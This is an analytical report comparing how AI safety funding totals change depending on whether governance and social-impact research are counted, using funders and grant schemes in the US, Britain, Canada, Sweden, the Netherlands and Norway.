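Spreading the grant over its five years adds $11 million to each year from 2019 to 2023, which raises the 2023 governance figure to $29.4 million, above technical safety. Many technical grants also run for several years, so a fair comparison would have to spread those as well. Still, how a compiler dates grants can matter as much as whether governance is included.

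### A digest that counts whole funds

A digest of AI safety funders from summer 2026 estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025 through 226 grants. The estimate is the sum of all public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, Navigating Transformative AI and another for global catastrophic risks. The digest has no separate figure for governance.

If only technical research counted, the $400 million would fall by about 60%, to Coefficient Giving's own figure of $157 million. Excluding governance but keeping capacity building would lower it by less.

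The $400 million is also higher than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the same year. This is odd, because Berger notes that the public grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. The second fund may include grants for other catastrophic risks, which would explain some of the difference.

The digest also classifies other funders' spending mostly by the name of the programme. Its forecast for 2026 includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effect on young people. TRAILS has a project on what AI literacy means to young people and their families, but a list of safety funders leaves it out.

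| Count | What it includes | Treatment of governance | Effect of removing governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, data to 2024 | Work on risks from advanced AI, mainly from safety donors and company safety teams | Included | Open Philanthropy's 2023 total falls from $46 million to $39.1 million or less |
| Dataset, July 2026 | Individual grants from safety donors, governments and companies | Separate subject | Technical and governance funding for 2023 falls from $43 million to $24.6 million |
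| Digest, summer 2026 | Public grants from safety programmes | Included, with no separate figure | Coefficient Giving's 2025 total falls from $400 million to somewhere above $157 million |

### Foundations that don't call it safety

Other donors have been funding research on AI and society for nearly a decade. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative began in 2017 with $27 million from funders including the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center led the work, which covered subjects such as algorithms in criminal justice.

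The Center for Effective Altruism estimated AI safety spending in 2017 at $9 million. Counting just a third of the initiative's money that year would have doubled the estimate.

In October 2025, ten foundations began a much larger effort, a five-year, $500 million initiative called Humanity AI (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The ten are Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*).

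Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that the members planned to grant some of the $500 million together and some on their own. The first joint grants came in May 2026. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million went to 12 organisations and another $10 million was set aside for an open call. Cummings counts the recipients differently, with $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for an "AI civics" project anchored by the research institute Data & Society.

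MacArthur has also announced $10 million of its own (*$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*). Together with the joint money, that makes about $28 million, less than 6% of the $500 million pledge, though grants by the other members would add to it. A compiler who entered the full pledge for 2025 would mostly be counting money that nobody had yet received.

The first grants pay for public education, policy research, journalism, help for communities that want to influence AI standards, and guidance for institutions that adopt AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*. The policy research and some of the work on standards could count as governance research. The journalism might help reduce harm by exposing it, but it is not research in the usual sense. Guidance on adopting AI resembles the TRAILS projects that help people use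 AI for some other purpose.

None of the three counts includes Humanity AI. The overview's data end before the coalition began. In the dataset, the named funders account for the full $763.6 million, and neither the coalition nor any of its members is among them. The digest covers 11 funders, none of which is one of the coalition's ten foundations. If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will give about $100 million a year, more than the digest reports for any funder in 2025 except Coefficient Giving.

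Some money from one member of the coalition, the Packard Foundation, does reach a safety total. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Packard among the backers of a fund for independent research on the most advanced AI models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The dataset counts $9.2 million from this fund, so Packard's contribution to it can count as safety money, while Packard's grants through Humanity AI don't.

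### Comparing similar grants

The different labels could reflect the topic of the research, the method, the risk it is meant to reduce, or who is paying. Three pairs of grants and programmes help separate these explanations. The pairs were chosen for their similarity, so they show that similar work can get different labels but not how often it does.

In November 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for a working group on AI policy and governance at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Ford's *Institute for Advanced Study Louis Bamberger and Mrs Felix Fuld Foundation*, the group would develop policy frameworks for "near- and long-term harms" and meet the public's expectation of safety and respect for rights. Ford filed the grant under "Technology".

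Open Philanthropy had made a similar grant in 2017. Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records $1,536,222 for two law professors to hire fellows, publish papers and hold workshops on the governance of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Both grants paid experts to work out AI policies and dealt with long-term dangers, although Ford's also covered current harms.

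Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving both support teaching people outside the AI industry about the technology, but for different reasons. Humanity AI wants the public to have more influence over AI, and its AI civics project is meant to improve public understanding of AI and help communities make decisions about it. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team funds BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that offers online courses on how AI could transform the world, because it wants more people to work on catastrophic risks.

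In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work on how AI will affect health and the economy, especially in poorer countries, with money from its global health and wellbeing work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the budget as $10 million to $30 million and lists policies for AI's disruption of labour markets among the suitable subjects. Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch's new programmes on the economics of AI, but as part of a grant it presents as AI safety.

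| Pair | Topic | Method | Intended risk | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's working group and UCLA's law fellows | Similar | Similar | Overlapping | Different |
| AI civics and BlueDot's courses | Overlapping | Similar | Different | Different |
| Global health call and Epoch's economics programmes | Overlapping | Similar | Different | Same |

The labels differ in every pair, so neither topic nor method explains them well. The economics pair is the best evidence that the intended risk matters, because both halves have the same funder. Coefficient Giving filed the research from its call *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* under the goal it was supposed to serve. The funder explains there that it had not considered, in most of its work on health and economic growth, that AI might transform the world, and that the call was meant to help fill this gap.

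The policy grants are the best evidence that a funder's identity affects whether its grants are counted as safety funding. Ford's grant description mentions safety, governance and long-term harms, so someone compiling a total from grants' stated aims would have good reason to include the grant, but someone starting from a list of safety funders would never read the description.

### Each side's reasons

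Safety funders concentrate on extreme risks because they think a catastrophe could happen soon and few other donors are trying to prevent one. In its call on governance, Coefficient Giving warned of catastrophic harm within perhaps 15 years. It generally looks for causes that are important, neglected and open to progress. These criteria give a donor with a limited budget a sensible reason to fund a study of how to stop the misuse of advanced models before another study of biased hiring tools, but they don't show that the hiring study is unrelated to safety.

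The foundations in Humanity AI are more concerned with who makes the decisions about AI. At the coalition's launch, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said "The stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies" (Associated Press, *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence*). The members already fund the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, and are extending that work to AI. They may see "safety" as too narrow a word, because a perfectly reliable system could still leave workers or voters with no say in how companies use it.

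Some of this work, such as research on who should hold power over AI, would fall outside even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. But Humanity AI's grants also aim to protect workers' rights and democratic institutions. A project that kept an employer from using AI to break labour law would reduce harm in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense.

In its account of AI governance, Open Philanthropy also credits useful work that other donors paid for, so some of these grants could count. By that standard, a study funded by the Ford Foundation could contribute as much to AI safety as one funded by a safety fund. To include it, someone compiling data on AI safety funding would have to search the grant lists of foundations that rarely use the word "safety".

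## Britain and Canada: safety institutes that pay for research on society

Governments don't always file social research outside safety. Britain and Canada each have a national AI safety institute, and both institutes pay for research on how AI affects workplaces, courts and other parts of society. (US agencies did nearly the reverse when they listed their own AI Safety Institute under the implications of AI.)

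Classifying grants by funder gives a sensible total for AI safety funding only if safety institutes and other public funders pay for different kinds of research, and in Britain the two overlap a good deal. This method counts every grant from a safety institute, whatever the researchers study, and excludes all others. It is quick because the compiler doesn't have to read project descriptions.

### Three British programmes outside the institute

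Most of Britain's public research grants come from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the national research councils. It has three large programmes on the responsible use of AI, and none of them has "safety" in its name.

The oldest is Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a £33 million programme that began in 2020. It covers driverless cars, robots and software that act with little or no human control. The programme aims to make them "trustworthy by default", according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* says this means the systems must work reliably and also suit their legal, ethical and social context. The programme therefore combines engineering with social research, much as TRAILS does.

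King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* divides the money into £11.7 million for a central hub and £3 million for each of seven research groups, a total of £32.7 million. University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* mentions only six groups, which would leave about £3 million for something else. National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* reports that Heriot-Watt University leads one group, which studies trust itself, with specialists in robotics, cognitive science and psychology.

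Responsible AI UK followed in 2023. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* puts its budget at £31 million, but the programme's own organisation, RAI UK, now puts it at £35 million. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives the programme's length as four years, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives five. The programme therefore costs between £6.2 million and £8.75 million a year, depending on which figures a compiler uses.

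In May 2024 Responsible AI UK awarded £12 million to five projects. Three of them, on health and social care, law enforcement, and financial services, shared £10.5 million, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). Of the other two, one is about using responsible AI to raise productivity and the other is about giving the public more say in how AI is designed. The programme also makes grants of £200,000. In its announcement of these grants, a researcher warned that AI could unintentionally widen the gender pay gap.

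The third programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), brings the arts, humanities and social sciences into research on AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council pays for it, and the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* gives the budget as £15.9 million over six years. That includes £2.4 million for fellowships in subjects such as data ethics, copyright law and digital design. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* gives the programme's end date as 2028, while UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* gives it as May 2029.

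BRAID has also given £3.5 million to three larger projects, which UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* describes as covering live music, the arts and the environmental governance of AI. The music project, which is about a fairer future for that industry, may be valuable, but few people would call it AI safety under any definition. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems is much harder to exclude, because testing whether a driverless car works reliably is a clear example of safety engineering.

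### The institute's grants for research on society

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute mainly tests models, but its first grant scheme, Systemic AI Safety, was for research on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse. The institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* describes the subject as drawing on research into "the impact of AI on people and society", which is very close to a definition of ELSI research.

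The UK government announced the scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* puts total funding at £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase for about 20 grants of up to £200,000. More than 300 teams applied. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed them, and the AI Security Institute chose the 20 listed in its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

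The list gives each project's title and researchers but not how much it received. The table below sorts the projects by their likely main output, judging from their titles and the institute's short summary. It assumes that the 20 teams shared the £4 million equally.

| Group | Projects | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Agents that operate computers; agents in games; secure running of AI models; agents that check information; AI decision theory; synthetic data for driverless vehicles; agents in telecoms; cooperation between agents | £1.6 million | 40% |
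| Social, legal and organisational research | Disinformation and public disorder; ethics in public services; operators' skills; investigating AI incidents; risks at work; AI in judicial decisions; AI in wearable devices | £1.4 million | 35% |
| Mixed or unclear | Investment guidance; accountability in "AI navigation"; language models in clinics; high-hazard workplaces; AI that works out where a photo was taken | £1 million | 25% |

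Some of these placements are guesses. The investment project's title, "Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", suggests a use of AI, but the institute's summary mentions finance only as an area where researchers are to map and reduce risks.

The project on decision theory is under technical safety even though its co-leader Ruth Chang is a philosopher. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. A small improvement to one would then not settle the choice, whereas it would if they were equal. Chang and her co-leader, the roboticist Nick Hawes, want to apply this idea to AI systems, which usually give every option a single score and pick the highest. A rule that excluded all ethics would probably exclude the project, although its aim is to make the systems themselves choose more safely.

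If only technical projects count, the first phase adds between £1.6 million and £2.6 million to the safety total, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The institute's mix is somewhat more technical than that of the TRAILS seed grants, where technical projects received about 29% of the money. The difference is smaller than one would expect between grants from a national safety institute and grants from an institute that federal agencies list under implications.

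### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, is much more technical. It funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The scheme opened on 30 July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 awards totalling £27 million. The average award was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a Systemic AI Safety grant.

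One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. In another project, the physicist Eva Silverstein and the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the method will produce.

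A third project is harder to classify. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired result. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users over time and what happens if its designers deliberately make it forget things. They also hope to design institutions and rules for AI systems already in use, which sounds more like governance research. The funders paid for all of it as alignment research, and someone who excluded social scientists by discipline would leave out a project directly about controlling AI.

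Only part of the £27 million is British public money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, and the other backers include Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, philanthropic funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The amounts of these other contributions are not published, so Britain's own share could be well below the remaining £21.4 million.

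The government also announced a second round for summer 2026. According to the scheme's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A funding total that included another £27 million based on the February announcement would have counted money that was never paid out.

### Similar projects with different funders

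The clearest overlap between the institute and the research councils is in criminal justice. Responsible AI UK gave nearly £3.5 million to PROBabLE Futures, a project on AI in law enforcement led by Marion Oswald at Northumbria University. In a press release distributed by Public (2024), Oswald says that an AI tool's output in one part of the system can change someone's life in another, for instance through a miscarriage of justice. The institute gave up to £200,000 to Ulster University's legal technology centre for research on AI agents in judicial decisions. Classifying projects by funder counts the Ulster project as AI safety funding and leaves out the Northumbria one, whose grant is at least 17 times as large.

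Another pair of projects concerns health care. Responsible AI UK has a large project on health and social care, and the institute is paying a company called Newton's Tree to study the oversight of language models in clinics. The overlap extends to engineering. The institute funds Coventry University to study the risks of developing driverless vehicles with AI-generated data, and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was set up partly to make driverless cars reliable. The method can therefore leave out technical safety research as easily as social research.

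The funders also overlap. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI, runs Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and helped lead the selection of the Systemic AI Safety grants. UKRI is also one of the Alignment Project's backers. Some universities take part in both UKRI programmes and institute projects. Southampton leads two of the UKRI programmes and shares an institute grant for research on AI and photo locations. Edinburgh leads BRAID and has researchers on three of the institute's projects.

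A compiler can infer something about a grant's purpose from who funds it. Every Systemic AI Safety grant is supposed to address a risk, whereas Responsible AI UK also funds work on productivity, and Southampton said in its announcement that the research will help in "maximising the value of this transformative technology". A grant from the institute is therefore more likely to be about preventing harm than one from Responsible AI UK. But this is only a tendency, and PROBabLE Futures alone has almost as much funding as the whole first phase of Systemic AI Safety.

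### The new name and the exclusion of bias

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

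Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of the department were dealing with those subjects. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias that combine technical and social methods, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely.

How much changed is disputed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the team had "always focussed on" security. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had explicitly worked on societal issues, including whether AI could manipulate public opinion. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the one announced in 2023, which had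 included social harms.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body and BRAID partner, was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle warned that a range of harms could go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government still planned to deal with them elsewhere. In his letter, Kyle partly answers this by naming the two other programmes, but he gives no budget for either.

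If safety funding is counted by funding body, the change could lower the total even if all the research continued. A study of bias in hiring software would count if the institute paid for it, but not if the same researchers did the same work with money from the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

### More social research after the change

The AI Security Institute expanded its social research after the February announcement, though readers of that announcement might have expected it to stop. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after it changed its name, introduces "Societal Resilience" as a new activity for 2025. Researchers were to use data, interviews, case studies and field observations to track how people and businesses use AI. The risks they planned to study include relying too heavily on AI, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and economic instability caused by changes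 in the labour market.

The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out four priorities the team later chose: dependence on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also said it would watch for effects on education, health care and justice. According to the institute's *Grants*, outside researchers could apply to the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, for £50,000 to £200,000 per project to study the four priorities.

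A second team studies how AI can influence people. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them. The other player has instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. People and a chatbot each play both roles, so researchers can compare how well they deceive and detect deception. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans, and most of the British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it isn't human. In a nanotechnology or genomics programme, such a survey would almost certainly count as ELSI research.

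This work was still growing in 2026. In May the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that its influence team has run dozens of studies over two years with more than 80,000 participants. One finding is that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's minds in short text conversations.

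The February announcement therefore seems to have changed which harms the institute studies more than which methods it uses. Psychologists and interviewers stayed if they studied manipulation, dependence or disruption, while research on fairness moved elsewhere. Anyone compiling funding figures who assumed that a "security" institute funds only engineering would be wrong about a good part of its research.

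HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026 and, separately, £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs. The institute's research agenda already included threats to the economy from changes in the labour market, so a study of clerical workers who lose their jobs to AI could count as safety research under one budget and economic policy under the other.

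### Britain's total by funding body

The table adds up the published budgets of the grant schemes. It uses UKRI's figure of £31 million for Responsible AI UK and leaves out the Challenge Fund.

| What counts as safety funding | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Institute grants, without the social or unclear Systemic AI Safety projects | £1.6m + £27m | £28.6 million |
| All institute grants | £4m + £27m | £31 million |
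| Institute grants and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | £31m + £33m | £64 million |
| Institute grants and all three UKRI programmes | £31m + £33m + £31m + £15.9m | £110.9 million |

In Britain, a compiler's most important decision is which funders to search. Including the responsible-AI programmes makes the total more than three and a half times as large, whereas removing the institute's own seven social projects lowers the £31 million by only £1.4 million, or less than 5%.

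These commitments cover different periods between 2020 and 2029, so they don't show what Britain spends in a year. The £31 million also covers only grants to outside researchers. Adding the £120 million from October 2026 raises the institute's figure to £151 million and the widest total to £230.9 million, which is then only about one and a half times as large. We don't know how much of the new money will pay for interviews, surveys and persuasion experiments, but it could easily be more than the £4 million of the first Systemic AI Safety grants.

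Whereas the narrowest total leaves out too much, the widest includes too much. It covers PROBabLE Futures and the engineers who work on driverless cars, but also live music and research on productivity. A compiler could get a better figure by starting with all four programmes and reading the project descriptions, but classification by funding body was meant to avoid that work.

### Canada counts bias research as safety

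The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Toronto research organisation, runs the institute's programme for academic researchers, and the National Research Council carries out government-directed projects.

CIFAR's programme supports technical work on making AI systems safer, but two of its projects would probably be called ELSI research elsewhere. One is about protecting courts from synthetic evidence, such as faked recordings. It needs computer scientists who can detect fakes and lawyers who know how judges decide what to admit. The other is about dialect bias, where a language model works less well for people who use a non-standard form of a language.

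If research is classified by who funds it, the dialect project counts as safety research in Canada, where the safety institute's programme pays for it. In Britain, it would fall outside the AI Security Institute's remit, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge or Responsible AI UK would probably fund it instead. Comparing the two institutes' total budgets would therefore include research on bias for Canada but not for Britain.

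If the Canadian institute's whole budget counts as AI safety funding, the total is C$50 million, or an average of C$10 million a year. Excluding social research would lower the total, but the number of social projects is a poor guide to their share of the money because the budget also covers staff and government projects. If social projects received a tenth of the budget, for example, the total would fall to C$45 million.

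A broader definition of responsible AI could also include the C$50 million in the 2024 package that funded the institute, set aside to retrain workers in sectors that AI may disrupt. That would double the total to C$100 million, but the money doesn't belong in a count of research because it pays for training. It is more like the education grants at TRAILS than a study of AI's effect on jobs.

Adding the British and Canadian totals together may count some money twice. The Alignment Project's website lists both the Canadian institute and CIFAR as funders, while the British government's February list includes only CIFAR, so the two names may refer to a single contribution. Any part of that contribution that came from the C$50 million is also included in Britain's £27 million. An international total should count that money once, preferably under Canada, since Canadian taxpayers provided it.

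## Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway: social research with its own AI budget

Some funders give research on AI and society its own budget, so nobody has to separate it from engineering afterwards. Two private foundations do this in Sweden, and the Dutch government's research council does it on a smaller scale. Norway made the social consequences of AI a theme of its main AI programme, but required every research centre to combine themes.

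### Sweden: private money on a national scale

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is Sweden's largest research programme. Since 2015 it has funded basic research in computing, trained doctoral students and recruited professors from abroad. A sister programme for humanities and society, WASP-HS, began in 2019 and studies the ethical, economic, social and legal effects of the same technologies.

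Both programmes are as large as many government ones, but most of their money comes from foundations linked to the Wallenberg family. A total for Swedish public spending should therefore exclude the foundations' grants. A total for philanthropy could include them, but a list of safety donors would omit both these grants and Humanity AI.

WASP-HS has SEK 765 million for 2019 to 2031, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP* puts that foundation's grant to the technical programme at SEK 5.1 billion for 2015 to 2031, 6.7 times as much. WASP started four years earlier, so the yearly ratio is about 5 to 1. WASP now reports a larger grant of SEK 6.2 billion and expects to continue until at least 2034, which leaves the yearly ratio almost unchanged. Universities and companies add another SEK 1 billion.

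Unlike the genome project's set-aside, the social research budget doesn't grow automatically with the technical one. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI* (2019) gives the WASP-HS budget as up to SEK 660 million, at a time when WASP had received SEK 3 billion. WASP's grant has since doubled, while the WASP-HS budget has grown by 16%.

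About 250 researchers and doctoral students work in WASP-HS. Their research topics include algorithms in the workplace, political communication and consumers' trust in AI. In 2025 the programme chose five new research clusters, which will share just over SEK 142 million over five years, according to Uppsala University's *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI’s societal impact* (2025).

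One of the five clusters studies how governments regulate AI and how AI is changing regulation itself. Another covers politics, including governance and the balance of power between countries. A third studies the risks of welfare agencies using AI, such as privacy breaches, biased decisions and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The fourth is about work, and the fifth is about culture and memory. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk or calls the research AI safety.

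The word "safe" appears instead on the technical side, where WASP listed "Resilient, Safe AI Systems" among the suggested subjects in a 2026 call for large team projects. WASP's leaders also describe the programme as "a lot about ensuring that systems work as intended", which is close to a definition of technical AI safety research. But they give no figure for this work, and WASP also covers subjects such as energy-efficient AI and robots that operate in space.

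This gap matters more than the classification of the social research. If the five clusters receive equal amounts, the two on regulation and politics will together get about SEK 11 million a year, less than 4% of what the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation gives WASP in an average year. Someone adding up Sweden's safety funding could therefore classify every WASP-HS project correctly and still get the total badly wrong by misjudging how much of WASP is safety research.

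The two budgets stay separate even when researchers work together. In 2026 WASP and WASP-HS opened their first joint call, worth SEK 8 million, with at most SEK 6 million from WASP and SEK 2 million from WASP-HS. The WASP money pays for postdoctoral researchers in its existing groups, and the WASP-HS money can pay the salaries of its own researchers. The split reflects who employs the researchers rather than what they study. A computer scientist on WASP money could spend two years building an AI tool for historians, which would be neither safety research nor research on AI's effects.

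### The Netherlands: one lab for each field of use

In January 2022 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded more than €10.9 million to five "ELSA Labs", which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI (*More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs*, 2022). Each lab concentrates on one area where people use AI, such as defence, public safety, health or the media.

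The Netherlands AI Coalition, which launched the call with NWO, describes the labs as "co-creative environments" and says they last five to six years. Researchers work with companies, public bodies and citizens, and are supposed to help develop technology that respects public values and constitutional rights. For two of the five proposals, a security network in The Hague ran workshops to bring partners together, according to Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022).

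In 2025, NWO funded a second round of four projects, including a lab on fair health care. The University of Amsterdam's *NWO grant for UvA ELSA Lab AI for Health Equity* (2025) explains that medical algorithms have shown bias by race, gender and social class, and that new European rules are meant to address this. The lab's researchers work with AI developers, citizens and other groups to develop guidelines, methods and recommendations. A health lawyer and a health communication specialist lead the lab, which has a €2.3 million grant, according to myScience's *NWO grant for ELSA Lab AI for equitable healthcare*.

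Suppose a hospital asked such a lab about a model that chooses which patients to invite for heart checks. Computer scientists could test whether the model misses more women than men, while lawyers worked out what European law requires of the hospital. Patients could help decide what the hospital should tell people who aren't invited. Many compilers would call the first task technical safety, the second governance and the third ELSI research. The lab is therefore a small bundled institute, even though its money comes from an ELSA budget.

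The first round shows the same mixture. The University of Amsterdam's *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives more than 2 million euros* (2022) lists the national research institute for mathematics and computer science as one of the lab's three partners. Leaving out the whole ELSA budget could therefore exclude some engineering too.

NWO and its partners described the first call with the words "human-centred" and "trust", not "safety". The lab on public safety does use the word, but in a different sense. Leiden University (2022) describes the lab's subject as the use of data to prevent, prepare for and limit "harm or disaster", with an analysis of the benefits and safeguards. A keyword search for "safety" would find this lab first, though much of its work, like the water filters in the nanotechnology count, may be about using the technology to protect people from other dangers.

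The defence lab comes closest to addressing extreme risks. It is led by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and studies unmanned robots and the fast processing of large amounts of data, among other subjects, according to TU Delft's *First round of ELSA Labs awarded* (2022). Research on who is responsible for a military robot's decisions could help prevent serious harm. But none of the labs says its aim is to prevent mass death or a loss of human control over AI.

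### Norway: a social theme inside every centre

In September 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least 1 billion kroner, then about $90 million, for AI research over five years. Bloomberg Law's *Norway to Boost AI Research Spending by $90 Million* (2023) reports that the money was partly for studying AI's effects on democracy, the economy and privacy. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said AI would change society in ways that people could not yet understand or control.

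The Research Council of Norway decided to fund four to six large centres that would combine disciplines, rather than create a separate social programme as the Swedish foundations did. Its call, *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)*, named three tracks: the consequences of AI for society, the technology itself, and innovation, meaning how to use AI. Each centre had to cover at least two tracks and include researchers from both technology and the social sciences or humanities. The council wanted a "significant" effort in every track but set no minimum share for any.

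The council received 50 applications and chose six centres in June 2025. It had planned to spend NOK 850 million on them but awarded about NOK 1.17 billion.

| Centre | Award | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | NOK 200 million | Accurate, interpretable and fair AI |
| Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI (SURE-AI) | NOK 200 million | Energy use, risk, ethics and robustness |
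| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | NOK 200 million | Robots |
| Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions | NOK 200 million | Decision support for industry and infrastructure |
| AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | NOK 200 million | Education and training |
| Center for AI & Creativity | NOK 173 million | The arts, copyright and regulation |

This money can't be divided by theme because the council publishes one amount per centre and describes the three tracks as overlapping. The centre for creativity, for example, studies both how AI can help musicians and how copyright law should treat the results. The council's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative* lists a separate research school on how AI affects the humanities and society, but gives no budget for it.

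TRUST is the Norwegian centre most like TRAILS. Its computer scientists and statisticians work on AI for health, justice and public policy. Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) will study how democracies respond to disinformation and how states and companies compete over AI. A research group on tort and insurance law is also taking part, according to the University of Bergen's *Participating in the AI Centre TRUST*. Tort law determines who pays for an injury, so this group could well work on the liability questions that are hardest to classify as ELSI or governance.

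Norwegian officials and researchers use the word "safe" for social research more freely than their Swedish and Dutch counterparts do. DHIS2's *HISP Centre researchers are part of new Norwegian national centre* (2025) gives the aim of TRUST as "safe, fair, and responsible AI". In the Norwegian government speech *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions* (January 2026), a minister gave the need for "safe and trustworthy AI" as a reason for funding all six centres.

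None of the six centres presents catastrophic risk as a subject. The Research Council of Norway's *KI-senterskisser* (2024) contains more than 100 early outlines, including some for centres with more explicit safety aims. The research institute Simula proposed a Norwegian Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security, which would have studied attacks that use AI and weaknesses in AI models, as well as ways to protect other digital systems with AI. Another group proposed KI-RISK, a centre for analysing and managing AI's risks to society. Neither name is among the winners, though some of the ideas may have moved to other bids. Simula now hosts SURE-AI.

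### What each country adds to a safety total

The table applies the counting rules to the most recent Swedish clusters, the first Dutch labs and the Norwegian centres. It assumes that clusters and labs in the same round receive equal amounts.

| Rule | Sweden: five clusters, SEK 142 million | Netherlands: five labs, €10.9 million | Norway: six centres, NOK 1.17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-award counting | 0 | 0 | NOK 400 million |
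| Exclusion | 0 | Close to 0 | Unknown technical share |
| Apportionment, governance qualifies | SEK 57 million | Unclear | Unknown |
| Apportionment, governance and harm-reducing social research qualify | SEK 85 million | About €6.5 million | Unknown |

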